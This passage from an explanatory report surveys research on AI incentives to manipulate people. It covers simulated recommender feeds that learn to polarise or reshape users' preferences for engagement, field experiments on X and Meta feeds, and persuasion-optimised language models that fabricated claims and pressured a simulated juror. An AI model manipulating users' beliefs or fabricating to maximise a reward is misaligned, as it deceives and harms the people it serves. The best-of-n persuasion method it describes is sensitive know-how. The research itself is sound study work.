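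*Discovering Agents* (2022) uses the feed example to raise a more basic doubt about incentives derived from diagrams. On one plausible interpretation, the recommender adapts its behaviour when the way it influences people changes, which suggests that it is influencing them in a goal-directed way. The paper argues that we can trust the derived incentives only if the rules connecting the other variables don't depend on anything else in the system. A click predictor that engineers keep retraining on the feed's own users could easily break this condition. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits, notably that the diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is and that someone has to know the causes and effects before drawing them.

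### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

Whether a system acts on an incentive depends partly on how engineers train it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn that behaviour more often than by chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* an incentive if it behaves that way. In the attached-user example, the incentive to create attachment is present for both systems but hidden from the one with a time horizon of a single session.

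The "shift" in their title is a change in the data an algorithm receives, caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A feed can cause this shift by changing people's interests or by driving away people who are hard to please. The unchangeable-user test misses these departures because they don't change anyone's tastes. To detect them, an examiner would also have to suppose that the set of users was fixed.

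Krueger and colleagues tested short-sighted learners, which count only the current round's reward, on a game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Short-sighted learners should therefore never cooperate, and those trained in the ordinary way almost never did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a learner and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although the learners were still short-sighted and the reward was the same. Copies that cooperated tended to benefit from having cooperated in the previous round, so they scored well and were copied.

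This can also happen without selection among copies. A basic learning method cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited the current move with some of the points that the previous one had earned.

Companies select in a similar way when they compare versions of a feed by total viewing time and keep the better one. Suppose a company tests two short-sighted versions over ten sessions, and one of them happens to show the topic to every new user first. That version is watched for 143 minutes per user and the other for 100, so the company launches it. The company has then selected a system that changes its users, even though nobody built one that plans ahead. If the test had lasted only one session, the company would have chosen the other version. This example extrapolates from Krueger and colleagues, who studied a training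 method and not corporate experiments, but it is a good reason for an examiner to ask how long a company's tests run.

*MONA* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent for the immediate results of each action and for an overseer's approval, but not for what happens later. Using the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, it proves that this method gives the agent an incentive to control only the state that its current action produces, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all later states. A feed trained this way would have no incentive to create attachment in the first session for the sake of the second. The proof covers only the training method, so a company could bring the incentive back by later selecting among such feeds by their long-run results.

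### Simulated feeds that change their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a planning system that could polarise its users. The system makes 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and is rewarded for clicks. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from each of the other sources. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on studies of social media users, that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

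Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, produced a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, the system first showed left-wing and centrist articles to identify the kind of user. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. For the second half, it showed left-wing articles to these users, who had become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no means of polarising centrists, and mostly showed them what they already liked.

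Rough arithmetic shows how this can increase total clicks. Showing seven right-wing articles instead of seven left-wing ones loses about two clicks (7 × 0.3). If the right-wing articles raised the user's chance of clicking from 40% to the maximum of 75%, the last fifteen articles would bring in about five extra clicks (15 × 0.35).

But a much cruder system earned similar rewards. It recommended the first ten articles at random and then kept to whichever source had done best. A company could apparently give up the polarising strategy without losing much reward. Repeated training runs still converged on that strategy, though, and engineers who looked only at the rewards would have no reason to suspect that the system had learned it.

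Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also measured how far a feed departs from what its users originally liked. Their simulated users choose less randomly once they acquire certain tastes, so a feed can earn more engagement by moving them towards those tastes. One feed maximised immediate engagement and another maximised long-run engagement. The researchers also scored the items users chose against the users' initial preferences and against the preferences they would have developed with a feed that selects at random.

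| Score | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run feed scored highest on engagement and lowest by both of the other standards. It concentrated users' preferences in one small region, while the short-sighted feed moved them in the same direction but less far. For the last column, the researchers added the two other scores to the feed's reward with equal weight, so the feed lost reward if it moved users away from either standard.

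The penalised feed got 30% less engagement than the long-run feed, and also less than the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree.

Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so the researchers trained a second model to infer the simulated users' preferences from what the feed had shown them and what they had chosen. On the sum of the three scores, a penalised feed trained with this model reached 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one. The model estimated the unpenalised feed's total at 7.17, more than twice its true value, but still ranked the two feeds correctly. This is encouraging for testing feeds before launch, though real users will be harder to model than simulated ones.

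### Penalising the change or removing the incentive

A penalty needs a baseline, and a random feed is a questionable one because it would make attachment look natural in the attached-user example. It would show the topic to about half of the users in the first session, and seven-eighths of all users would be attached after three sessions.

Scoring sessions by the user's initial preferences avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how much weight the score gets. A neutral user would value ten sessions of the topic at 80 minutes and ten sessions of news at 100. If engineers add this score to the actual minutes with equal weight, the topic still wins by 223 to 200. The system would show news only if they gave the score a weight of more than 2.15. A feed that tried to keep its users exactly as they were would also be undesirable, as Carroll and colleagues point out, because people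 change for good reasons too.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, build something like the unchangeable-user test into training, which avoids having to decide how heavily to penalise change. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately, as a person's political beliefs might be. Engineers reward the system only for effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. In the attached-user example, they would score ten sessions of the topic as if the user had stayed neutral. This comes to 80 minutes, so the system shows news.

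The system can still respond to changes that it didn't set out to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short way, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river. An agent trained with the new method takes the long way round. If the person falls into the river by accident, however, it takes the short way, and it has no incentive to help them out of the water. Similarly, if a friend gets the user interested in the court case, the feed can respond to her new interest by showing her the topic.

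They also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, in which people become more interested in whatever the feed shows them. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. An accurate feed shows people more of what they like, which makes them like it more, and even a feed that chose at random caused some drift.

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which moves learners between groups of users so that no learner benefits from the changes it has caused. This worked well in their simple games, but when Farquhar and colleagues tested it in the news feed, preferences drifted less at first and more later, because the method also made the recommendations more accurate.

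Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They don't know how to prove stability for a real system. If the videos someone finds most interesting also radicalise him, a feed with no incentive to radicalise him will still do so.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a person's preferences change instead. Its method compares their preferences under a proposed system with those under a baseline, and caps both the total difference over time and the shift in any single step. In principle, this would catch drift that no incentive explains. It still needs a baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right one varies with cultural and developmental context.

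There may be no objective that avoids such trade-offs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight natural definitions of serving someone whose preferences an AI can influence, and finds that all of them may either permit undesirable influence or make the AI impractically cautious. For example, the attached user would have chosen news before her first video on the court case, but would choose the court case after it. Counting only her earlier preference would stop her from ever changing her mind, and counting only her later one would justify whatever the feed had done to her.

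### Russell's claim about predictable users

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, claimed in 2019 that a recommender can perform well by manipulating users into more predictable preferences instead of catering to their existing tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that his concern is with reinforcement learning, which can take into account how a recommendation influences the user over the long term.

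A feed can get more reward when people become more predictable, even if they don't become any keener on videos. Suppose a viewer wants football on half of her evenings and cookery on the rest, and the feed can't tell which evening is which. It will choose correctly about half of the time. If she came to want football every evening, the feed would always choose correctly, though she would be no keener on videos than before.

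The formal work gives good support to the claim that feeds *can* gain in this way, but much less to the claim that they do. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that users would polarise, and Krueger and colleagues assumed that interest grows with exposure. Carroll and colleagues write that they chose a set-up in which the long-run feed would act on its incentive, and that real settings may not all be like this. Their paper, which Russell co-wrote, also states that the degree to which manipulative influence occurs in practice "has yet to be measured". Rohin Shah's point that an incentive justifies raising a hypothesis, but not believing it, also applies to these simulations.

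The incentive may also be weak. Changing someone's tastes probably takes many videos, each of which affects viewing time immediately. If it took 20 viewings to become attached, the planning system would have to lose 40 minutes of viewing, and it would recover them only after eight sessions with an attached user. The strategy would still increase total viewing by someone who opens the app every day. But to learn it, the system would have to trace a gain back over several weeks to particular videos among hundreds, which is hard, as Narayanan observed of loyalty. If the videos that change people are also the ones they watch longest, the feed will show them for the immediate reward, and the change will be a side effect.

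Users may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing opinions. In the model, recommendations eventually stop directly affecting these users' opinions, but the users also consume less content. How many people behave this way would have to be measured.

But the conditions that worried Russell have become more common. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described long-term engagement as an increasingly common target for recommenders, and cited work by YouTube, Meta and others in which reinforcement learning significantly improved performance. Those improvements might come from better recommendations, from changed users or from both, and we can't tell which from a rise in engagement.

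Records from a real feed may not settle the matter either. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports on a field experiment, explains how a temporary intervention can alter what people see long after it ends. If a recommender underestimates someone's interest in a subject, it rarely shows that subject and so collects little evidence of its mistake. Showing the subject more often for a while provides that evidence. The feed then changes because the system has learned more about the user, even if the user's tastes have stayed the same.

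Suppose someone watched videos about the court case for 8 minutes the first time and 15 minutes every time after that. She may have become attached to the case, or the feed may have discovered which court-case videos she would have enjoyed all along. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to randomly assign people to different feeds and measure their beliefs and tastes outside the feed, as some have done on X and Meta's platforms.

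## Measuring whether an attention-seeking feed changes beliefs

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds, and people otherwise use the platform as usual. Without random assignment, researchers can't tell whether clips of robberies make people worry about crime or worried people watch more of the clips.

### The steps of a field experiment

1. The researchers assign people to feeds at random. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in respects that nobody measured.
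2. They choose a comparison feed. This is often a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. It isn't neutral, since it favours accounts that post often, so any effect is relative to it.
3. They fix the outcomes in advance and register them publicly. Someone who tests twenty unrelated outcomes can expect about one to pass the usual 5% test by luck, and might report only that one.
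4. They check compliance. Some participants go back to their old feed, and these people probably differ from those who don't. Researchers therefore normally compare everyone by the feed that chance gave them (an *intention-to-treat* estimate), which tends to understate the effect of using the feed.
5. They track dropout. If a feed annoys moderates so much that they leave the study, the remaining participants will look more extreme even though nobody has changed their mind.
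6. They follow up. A survey on the last day can show that beliefs changed, but only a later one can show that the change lasted.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user doesn't follow. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after the experiment. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest used the chronological one.

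The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Comparing people who switched feeds with those who stayed gives the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who began on the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off for people who began on the algorithmic feed.

About 85% of participants said they had always or mostly kept to their assigned feed. In a smaller group, a browser extension recorded the actual setting, and 89% had complied. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who didn't (22.7% compared with 20.9%). The researchers repeated the analysis under extreme assumptions about who had left, and concluded that dropout did not explain the results.

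The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.12 would move someone in the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. *P* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the switch did nothing.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 (*P* = 0.014) | −0.06 (*P* = 0.081) |
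| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (*P* = 0.016) | 0.04 (*P* = 0.150) |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 (*P* = 0.026) | 0.00 (*P* = 0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (*P* = 0.007) | 0.01 (*P* = 0.773) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (*P* = 0.004) | 0.02 (*P* = 0.453) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (*P* = 0.824) | 0.00 (*P* = 0.883) |
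| Low wellbeing | 0.03 (*P* = 0.344) | 0.01 (*P* = 0.632) |

In raw percentages, 19.6% of people who began on the chronological feed and stayed there thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. Of those who stayed, 33.4% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 40.9% of those who switched.

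Policy priorities shifted towards issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Agenda-setting research would predict such a shift from almost any change in what people read about. The results on Trump and Ukraine go further because they concern people's opinions, not just which subjects they think about.

Neither switch changed which party people supported or their *affective polarisation*, the gap between how they felt about their own party and the other one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes may be too rigid to change in a few weeks. The people whose opinions did change seem to have been mostly Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

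Switching on the algorithm increased engagement and changed political opinions, but the change in opinions may have been a side effect. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological one, so engagement may have risen because people found more posts they enjoyed.

### The accounts people followed

Switching the algorithm on changed opinions, but switching it off didn't change them back. Gauthier and colleagues explain this by the accounts that people followed. Their browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11.3% and 26.7% respectively. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The share of liberal posts was only about one percentage point higher in the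 algorithmic feed.

People who switched the algorithm on began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. At the end, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Conservative activists accounted for the whole increase in followed activists.

Posts from accounts that someone follows also appear in their chronological feed, so the researchers looked at what participants would have seen with the algorithm off. After people had used the algorithm for seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Participants who had used the algorithm before the experiment were presumably already following more of these accounts, and kept following them when the researchers moved them to the chronological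 feed.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Nobody randomly assigned people to follow particular accounts, so the new accounts may not have caused the change in opinions. The two groups also differed from the start, as people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often had a college education and used X more for hard news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics made little difference, but unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it.

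Press coverage has gone further than the evidence. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* adds in its headline that the effect "doesn't wear off quickly". But no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again, and the last survey came at the end of the seven weeks. The claim that opinions persist is an inference from two different groups of people.

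### How small an effect the experiment could detect

Only 1,206 participants began on the chronological feed, so the results for switching the algorithm on depend on about a quarter of the sample. For all policy and news attitudes combined, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. An interval of this kind extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives a standard error of

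$$\frac{0.21-0.04}{2\times1.96}\approx0.043.$$

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For this, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 to pass the 5% test and another 0.84 to pass it four times in five):

$$2.8\times0.043\approx0.12.$$

The experiment would therefore often have missed effects much below 0.12. It would have detected a true effect of 0.06 less than 30% of the time, and one of 0.03 about 10% of the time. Detecting an effect of 0.06 reliably would take four times as many people, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. That means about 4,800 people who begin on the chronological feed, or nearly 20,000 participants if only a quarter begin there. Gauthier and colleagues did not formally calculate a sample size beforehand, and recruited as many people as their budget allowed.

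When estimates are imprecise, the statistically significant ones also tend to be too large. An estimate here had to exceed about 0.085 to be significant at the 5% level, so if the true effect were 0.06, any significant positive estimate would be at least 40% too high. The result is good evidence that opinions moved, but a less reliable measure of how much.

Imprecision doesn't explain why switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect. That comparison had three times as many participants as the one for switching it on, and the published *P* value implies a standard error of about 0.023 for the combined attitudes. The 95% interval is therefore roughly −0.03 to 0.06, whereas a full reversal would have been −0.12. If switching off undid switching on, the two estimates should also add up to roughly zero. They add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05, so chance is unlikely to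 explain the asymmetry.

The result for partisanship and polarisation is also fairly precise: by the same method, the experiment rules out an effect of switching on the attention-seeking feed larger than about 0.04 in either direction. The researchers had asked about these attitudes in the first survey, so they could adjust for each person's starting point. They asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only at the end. An examiner with a limited budget can gain a lot of precision by asking every important question both before and after the experiment.

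### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Earlier research on Meta's platforms had suggested that feeds had little effect on political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithms to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months.

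A companion experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Scimex, a science news service, reports that this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news as a result, but their polarisation did not change significantly. So a feed can affect what people know without detectably affecting which side they favour. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), Guess concludes that there is "limited evidence" of effects on political attitudes and behaviour off the platform.

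The samples were large enough to detect an effect on affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, so this is strong evidence against a sizeable effect of *leaving* an algorithmic feed for three months. It is much weaker evidence about starting to use one. Guess and colleagues' experiment corresponds only to the half of the X experiment in which users switched the algorithmic feed off, and Gauthier and colleagues found no political effects in that half either.

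If followed accounts explain the asymmetry, leaving a platform should have more effect than changing the feed, because it also removes those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. The experiment supports their explanation less than it appears to, because its measure of polarisation included how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, which naturally changes when someone stops using Facebook. Without this item, the effect was half as large, and the narrower measures of feelings towards the parties showed no significant change.

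### Re-ranking individual posts

Switching people to a chronological feed changes many things at once, so researchers can instead leave the platform's algorithm running and use a browser extension to move particular posts up or down. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X with 1,256 people over ten days in the summer of 2024, leaving their feeds unchanged for the first three days for comparison. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and marked those with at least four.

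In one experiment, the extension moved the marked posts far down the feed, reducing participants' exposure to them by 91%. Afterwards, participants rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 0-to-100 scale than the control group did. In the other experiment, the extension inserted an average of about 11 extra marked posts a day, and participants rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not significantly in the survey afterwards.

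These estimates are imprecise. The interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which implies a standard error of about one degree. Piccardi and colleagues had used a pilot with 70 people to plan for a 95% chance of detecting a two-degree effect, but with this standard error the chance was only about 50%. It is reassuring that the two experiments produced effects of similar size in opposite directions, and that questions placed in the feed gave similar results.

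The researchers compare the size of the effects with about three years of rising hostility between American parties. But they surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so we don't know whether the warmer feelings lasted even a month.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a newer, longer trial that covered more platforms. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives, which applied to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and moral outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties. The last added news from reliable sources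 with varied politics.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. Two had statistically significant effects on their own: the one that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044). The added news was meant to improve people's knowledge of current affairs, but had no significant effect on it.

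These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers had preregistered ten main outcomes, and three were significant at the 5% level. If the ten outcomes were independent and there were no real effects, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. All five alternatives shifted polarisation in the same direction, but they were compared with the same control group, so the five results are not independent. The final survey also drew only 3,739 responses, compared with 16,823 at sign-up, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed.

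The effects on engagement were small and inconsistent. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and in an exploratory analysis the hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts. So a platform may gain little engagement from the posts that turn people against each other. In the longer trial, though, participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

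### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree partly because their results are described as "an effect" or "no effect". Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 0.027, which is too small for the X experiment to have distinguished from zero and slightly below what the Meta study was designed to detect. All three results are compatible with small effects on affective polarisation.

The experiments also changed different things. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content but less incivility, and these changes may have had opposite effects on their attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile posts regardless of who wrote them, whereas a chronological feed still shows every hostile post from the accounts someone follows. This difference could explain why demoting hostile posts warmed people's feelings within a week, while replacing the algorithm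 with a chronological feed had no measurable effect in seven weeks. It also fits the explanation based on followed accounts.

The choice of questions also matters. A researcher who asked only about party loyalty would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions on recent events, where people's views may have been less firm.

Finally, platforms differ and change over time. X attracts people who want to discuss politics, and the experiment took place in 2023, about a year before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. X has since changed its ranking formula. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports newer research on what the platform promotes. The headline finding concerns Democrats, whereas the 2023 experiment changed opinions mainly among Republicans and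 Independents. Both findings can be true, since a feed can promote posts that upset one group while changing the opinions of another. But an examiner shouldn't assume that an effect measured in 2023 still has the same size or political direction.

### Separating engagement from the owner's other choices

The X experiment tested the feed as X had built it, so we can't tell how much of the political change came from ranking by engagement and how much from the company's other decisions. The smaller share of posts from news organisations, for example, could have either cause. Software that predicts replies and likes might rank these posts low because they receive few of either, but participants would see the same result if X had written a rule specifically to demote news.

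There is some evidence on both sides. According to The News Minute, a 2022 audit found that Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of seven countries. Musk had not yet bought the company, so his preferences can't be the original cause of the tilt. The article also describes its author's research on Musk's account. After he endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, his views per post rose by 138% and his reposts by 238%, while other prominent accounts gained far less. A change to the algorithm might explain this, but people had reason to read Musk because he had just entered the campaign on the day of an assassination attempt. The rise also came after the experiment, so it can't explain the results from 2023.

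To isolate the engagement objective, researchers would have to randomly vary the weight on engagement while keeping the available posts and all other rules the same. An audit of Twitter from February 2023, which Stray and colleagues cite, came close to this for people's immediate reactions. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

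Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological set. Reading the algorithm's selection made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Users slightly preferred its selection overall (by 0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). It seems people often respond to political posts they would rather not see.

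The researchers then re-sorted the same tweets, about twenty per user, by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The result was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, which suggests that ranking by engagement is partly responsible for the hostility. But most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility *towards* the other side hardly fell, so a feed ranked by stated preferences could be calmer but more one-sided. Because users reported their reactions right after each tweet, the audit can't show whether months of such a feed would change lasting beliefs.

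People's stated preferences also vary with how much they use social media. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) varies the reward for engagement more directly, in a controlled experiment. Rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme material. This is better evidence about the objective than a comparison of two finished feeds. But the result is the joint effect of two features, so a company can't infer from it what would happen if it removed only one.

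### Effects on what people post

All the field experiments described here changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms that otherwise stayed the same. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that such experiments miss a second effect. When feeds rank posts by engagement, people who post learn which messages spread, and this gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. He suggests this helps explain the mixed findings on short-term effects.

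Suppose a journalist starts writing angrier headlines because they reach more people. Her followers who use a chronological feed will see those headlines too. An experiment comparing that feed with an attention-seeking one will miss the harm that reaches both groups, even if it has a million participants.

Stray and colleagues expect their alternative rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because creators would adapt and less polarised users would share less polarising posts. They also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their reading. Their expectation is reasonable, but their trial can't confirm it. A platform could test it by changing the ranking for some whole communities and not others, then comparing what people in each wrote and came to believe.

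## Measuring what systems built to persuade achieve

The experiments on feeds tested for changes in belief that operators had not designed the software to produce. Measuring such changes seems easier when operators do design a system to produce them, because the reward is already a measure of belief, such as the before-and-after score $\mu_T-\mu_0$ (the *persuasion reward*).

Suppose a chatbot argues for building more nuclear power stations, and its users' average agreement rises from 45 to 57 on a 100-point scale. A control group chats with a bot about gardening, and its average rises from 45 to 48, perhaps because people have now thought about the question twice. The effect of the argument is

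$$(57-45)-(48-45)=9,$$

although the chatbot's reward is 12 points.

The lack of a control group does less harm in training. Training methods often compare several conversations that start from the same belief, so the three points that would have occurred anyway raise every score by about the same amount. The system can still learn which conversations work best. But anyone who treats its average reward as the size of its effect will overestimate that effect.

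A control group doesn't solve every problem either. Some people may guess what the researchers hope to find and politely agree. It therefore helps to measure more than one outcome:

- **Stated belief** is the answer someone gives just after the conversation.
- **Lasting belief** is the answer the same person gives weeks or months later.
- **Action** is what the person does, such as signing a petition, donating or buying.

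### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and its university partners. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, report three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. The researchers told each model which side to take on one of 707 political issues. They measured its effect by comparing these participants' average final opinion with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

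The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points. The table shows how much various changes added.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Newer instead of older post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Selecting replies by predicted belief change, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies by predicted belief change, commercial models | 0.6 |
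| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

*Post-training* is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The researchers compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they assumed differed only in post-training. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 points the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

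The researchers used a persuasion reward to select the chatbot's replies to real people. They trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's belief. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations produced no significant gain. Actors with little money could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot if they had the data on belief change.

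Personalisation had little effect, never more than one point in any version. The models received each person's initial opinion and, in some versions, characteristics such as age and party. A company with years of someone's private messages might personalise more effectively, but these experiments don't support the common fear that personal data is what makes AI persuasive.

Instructing models to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, which draws on people's own experiences, are both techniques from research on persuasion, but they did worse than the simple instruction. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

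### The cost in accuracy

Models that made more claims were generally more persuasive. Across the eight strategies tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the additional claims were often less reliable. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting replies by predicted belief change also reduced the open models' accuracy by about 2 points.

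The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations using this combination contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or six or seven per conversation. The average condition had fewer than six claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to persuade people. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use fabricated information, but this was a weak test because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they add more claims. If so, rewarding persuasion would lower accuracy even though nobody rewarded falsehood, because the reward favours more claims and doesn't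 penalise wrong ones.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found much more fabrication when researchers trained a model directly on the persuasion reward. They had two small language models act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three messages to convince a juror, played by another language model. The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

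The researchers then tested the models on 100 other cases with a stubborn juror, whose initial belief was 0.1. After 100 training steps, the smaller model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 and the larger one's from 0.37 to 0.86. But invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which the researchers classify as coercive. The models also fabricated more when they promoted house viewings or gave nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

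Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in belief, so the models had acceptable ways to earn the reward. Some of the invented claims weren't deliberate lies, since the models classified them as true when the researchers asked directly. The models became worse at identifying fabrications as training continued.

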